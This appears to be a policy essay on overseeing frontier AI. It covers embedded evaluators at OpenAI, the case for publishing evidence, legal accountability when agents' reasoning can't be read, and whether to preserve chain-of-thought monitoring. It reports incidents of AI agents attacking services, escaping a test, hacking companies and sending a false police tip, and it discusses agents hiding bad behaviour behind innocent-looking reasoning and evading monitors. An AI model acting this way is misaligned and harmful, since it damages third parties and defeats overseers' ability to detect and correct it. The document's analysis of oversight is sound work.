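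Apollo Research asks for "employee-equivalent access". Company leaders had already accepted the idea in principle. In September, several called for slowing frontier development, with embedded evaluators as a first step. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

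More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They also say a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Each company should admit several organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree.

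The first agreements fall short of some of this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will investigate the four claims about subversion that Apollo says every developer must be able to make.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but argues that the pilot does not give evaluators the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI says it is fulfilling its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

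OpenAI has promised to give Apollo selected models, training checkpoints and records for the first stage. An evaluator can find problems in this selection but can't use it to show that there are none elsewhere. One claim Apollo wants to establish, that monitors cover every internal use, is particularly hard to check this way because the gap might be in a system that nobody thought to include.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

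METR has a narrower remit but more freedom within it. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will use its tools for examining models' internal computations to help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, which raises a question about its independence. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, it would be hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition about other business, though it may still make OpenAI's models safer.

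Even evaluators with perfect access would not have time to review everything. At ten minutes per transcript, six people who did nothing else for four months could read about 23,000, less than half the number of simulated tasks in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. Evaluators will have to rely on samples and automated tools, some of them probably the company's own. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described how rapid development and sharply rising computing costs were already straining the people who test frontier models.

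### Publishing the evidence before auditing the claims

Ajeya Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way to check it. In the essay of 25 September, Cotra argues that the study of loss of control has neither, because no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

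Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risks, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement on every hard question.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

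Cotra criticises approaches built on verifying or falsifying developers' claims, as Apollo's is, but the two differ less than this suggests. Apollo has written its own claims, such as the four it will test at OpenAI, so its evaluators don't depend on whatever vague assurances a company has published. Both want the results made public. They differ more over what evaluators should do when nobody knows how to test a claim. Cotra thinks most of the work is finding out how, and that an early verdict could give a false impression that the matter is settled.

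Cotra accepts that secrecy limits what evaluators can publish. METR described its methods when it reported on the Hugging Face incident, but did not release its prompts or code. Conclusions from the pilot at OpenAI may be harder to check, since OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out evidence that supports them. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo's judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid.

Companies could also report confidentially to a government. Constantin points out that the European Union's code of practice turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 into a filing with the EU's AI Office. A regulator can see trade secrets that a company would never publish. But a confidential filing wouldn't help other companies copy a good method, and outside scientists couldn't check the regulator's conclusions.

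### Why unreadable reasoning matters in law

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 18 November, that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents had run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a test and hacked several companies.

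O'Keefe and Winter describe AI as having "turned guilty" and call the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy. Existing law imposes duties on persons, though, so an AI system can't be guilty of anything. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to. If an AI agent does harm, a person or a company is legally responsible.

To decide who is responsible for an AI agent's action, a court often needs to know why the agent acted. Suppose a company's billing agent deletes a folder of customer records that a court has ordered the company to keep. A manager might have told it to, which could be a crime. An outsider might have planted the instruction on a web page, and would then be chiefly to blame. The agent might have mistaken the records for temporary files because of a known fault in the model, in which case the customers might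 have a claim against the developer. Or it might have been covering up its own poor work. The log shows the same deletion in every case. Investigators may be able to tell these explanations apart if the agent wrote out its reasoning, but they may have to guess if it reasoned without text.

Criminal law would be difficult to apply even if an AI agent's reasoning were readable. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains that American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for what its senior managers do. Both require a human with a guilty mind, and an agent is neither an employee nor a manager. Proof that an agent meant to cause harm would not be enough to convict its developer, but the agent's reasoning could show that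 it was following a manager's instruction or had stated its plan where the company's monitor should have seen it.

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused their injury, though not that the defendant intended it. In *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, Charles (2026) argues that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, the evidence of causation may never have been recorded. Charles is writing about automated systems in general, but agents that exchanged lists of numbers instead of messages would make the problem worse, because a company could keep every log and still be unable to tell what one agent had told another.

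*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Readable reasoning is also central to this proposal, because many laws depend on purpose or knowledge. A false statement, for example, may be fraud if the speaker knows it is false and an innocent mistake otherwise. A developer that can observe only what an agent does would find it hard to show that the agent respects such a law.

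The legal argument is weaker where liability doesn't depend on reasons. A court can sometimes hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without finding that anyone was careless. Records of a company's own decisions, such as emails and budgets, will also exist whether or not its models reason in words. Written reasoning can also mislead a court. A judge who believed Mythos 5's excuse for its July attacks might wrongly conclude that the model had made an honest mistake.

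Liability can discourage companies from keeping good evidence. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), Michael Celone and colleagues argue that the analysis a company needs to find the cause of an incident also gives plaintiffs evidence of fault. As a result, they argue, companies do too little of this analysis, and their boards lack information they need to oversee the business. By the same logic, a developer would have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to prefer a model that reasons without text, because it would leave less evidence for plaintiffs to use.

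Rules about evidence could change that incentive. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A company could apparently report an incident on time and then delete the agent's reasoning. Lawmakers could require companies to preserve such records and let courts hold missing records against a company. Lawmakers could also address Celone and colleagues' concern by restricting how plaintiffs use a company's internal analysis, though this would make it harder for some injured people to prove their case.

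### Preserving readable reasoning or moving beyond it

Some people distrust the reasoning that these proposals would preserve, because it can leave out what drove a model's answer. In September, Brodsky (2026) reported new research in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Marcus also calls this kind of monitoring imperfect but wants to keep it.

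Those positions are compatible because a monitor can be useful if it gets a clue often enough, even without a faithful account of everything a model computes. For the same reason, Redwood's stress tests measure how often the monitor catches the agent, not whether each sentence is true. The Frontier Model Forum wants standard tests of whether the text is faithful as well as clear and coherent, but regards reasoning as one of several layers of protection.

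Researchers also disagree less about the value of readable reasoning than the argument over Astra suggested. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Elizabeth Barnes of METR co-wrote the 2025 warning with researchers from the companies, including Pachocki, who has since warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. Apollo still says that models' reasoning "must remain legible".

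Outside researchers and lawyers differ over how much to give up to keep AI easy to monitor, and who should decide. Marcus thinks companies should rule out a technique that makes monitoring harder. Delaney, Guest and Araujo look to public policy in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, because they think monitoring could become more important to public safety and national security as people use AI where more is at stake. Redwood would wait for better scientific evidence before settling the trade-off, and wants companies to state publicly how they are making it in the meantime. This is the most practical position while the costs are unknown, but a company could disclose everything Redwood asks for and still adopt the less readable design.

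The choice between preserving readable reasoning and replacing it depends largely on whether models' design or their general ability is causing its decline. If the cause is mainly design, a shared rule against the worst architectures would be worth some lost performance. If it is mainly ability, such a rule would only delay the decline, and money would be better spent on examining models' internal computations. So far only the companies have the data to tell which cause matters more, because outsiders can't compare unreleased prototypes.
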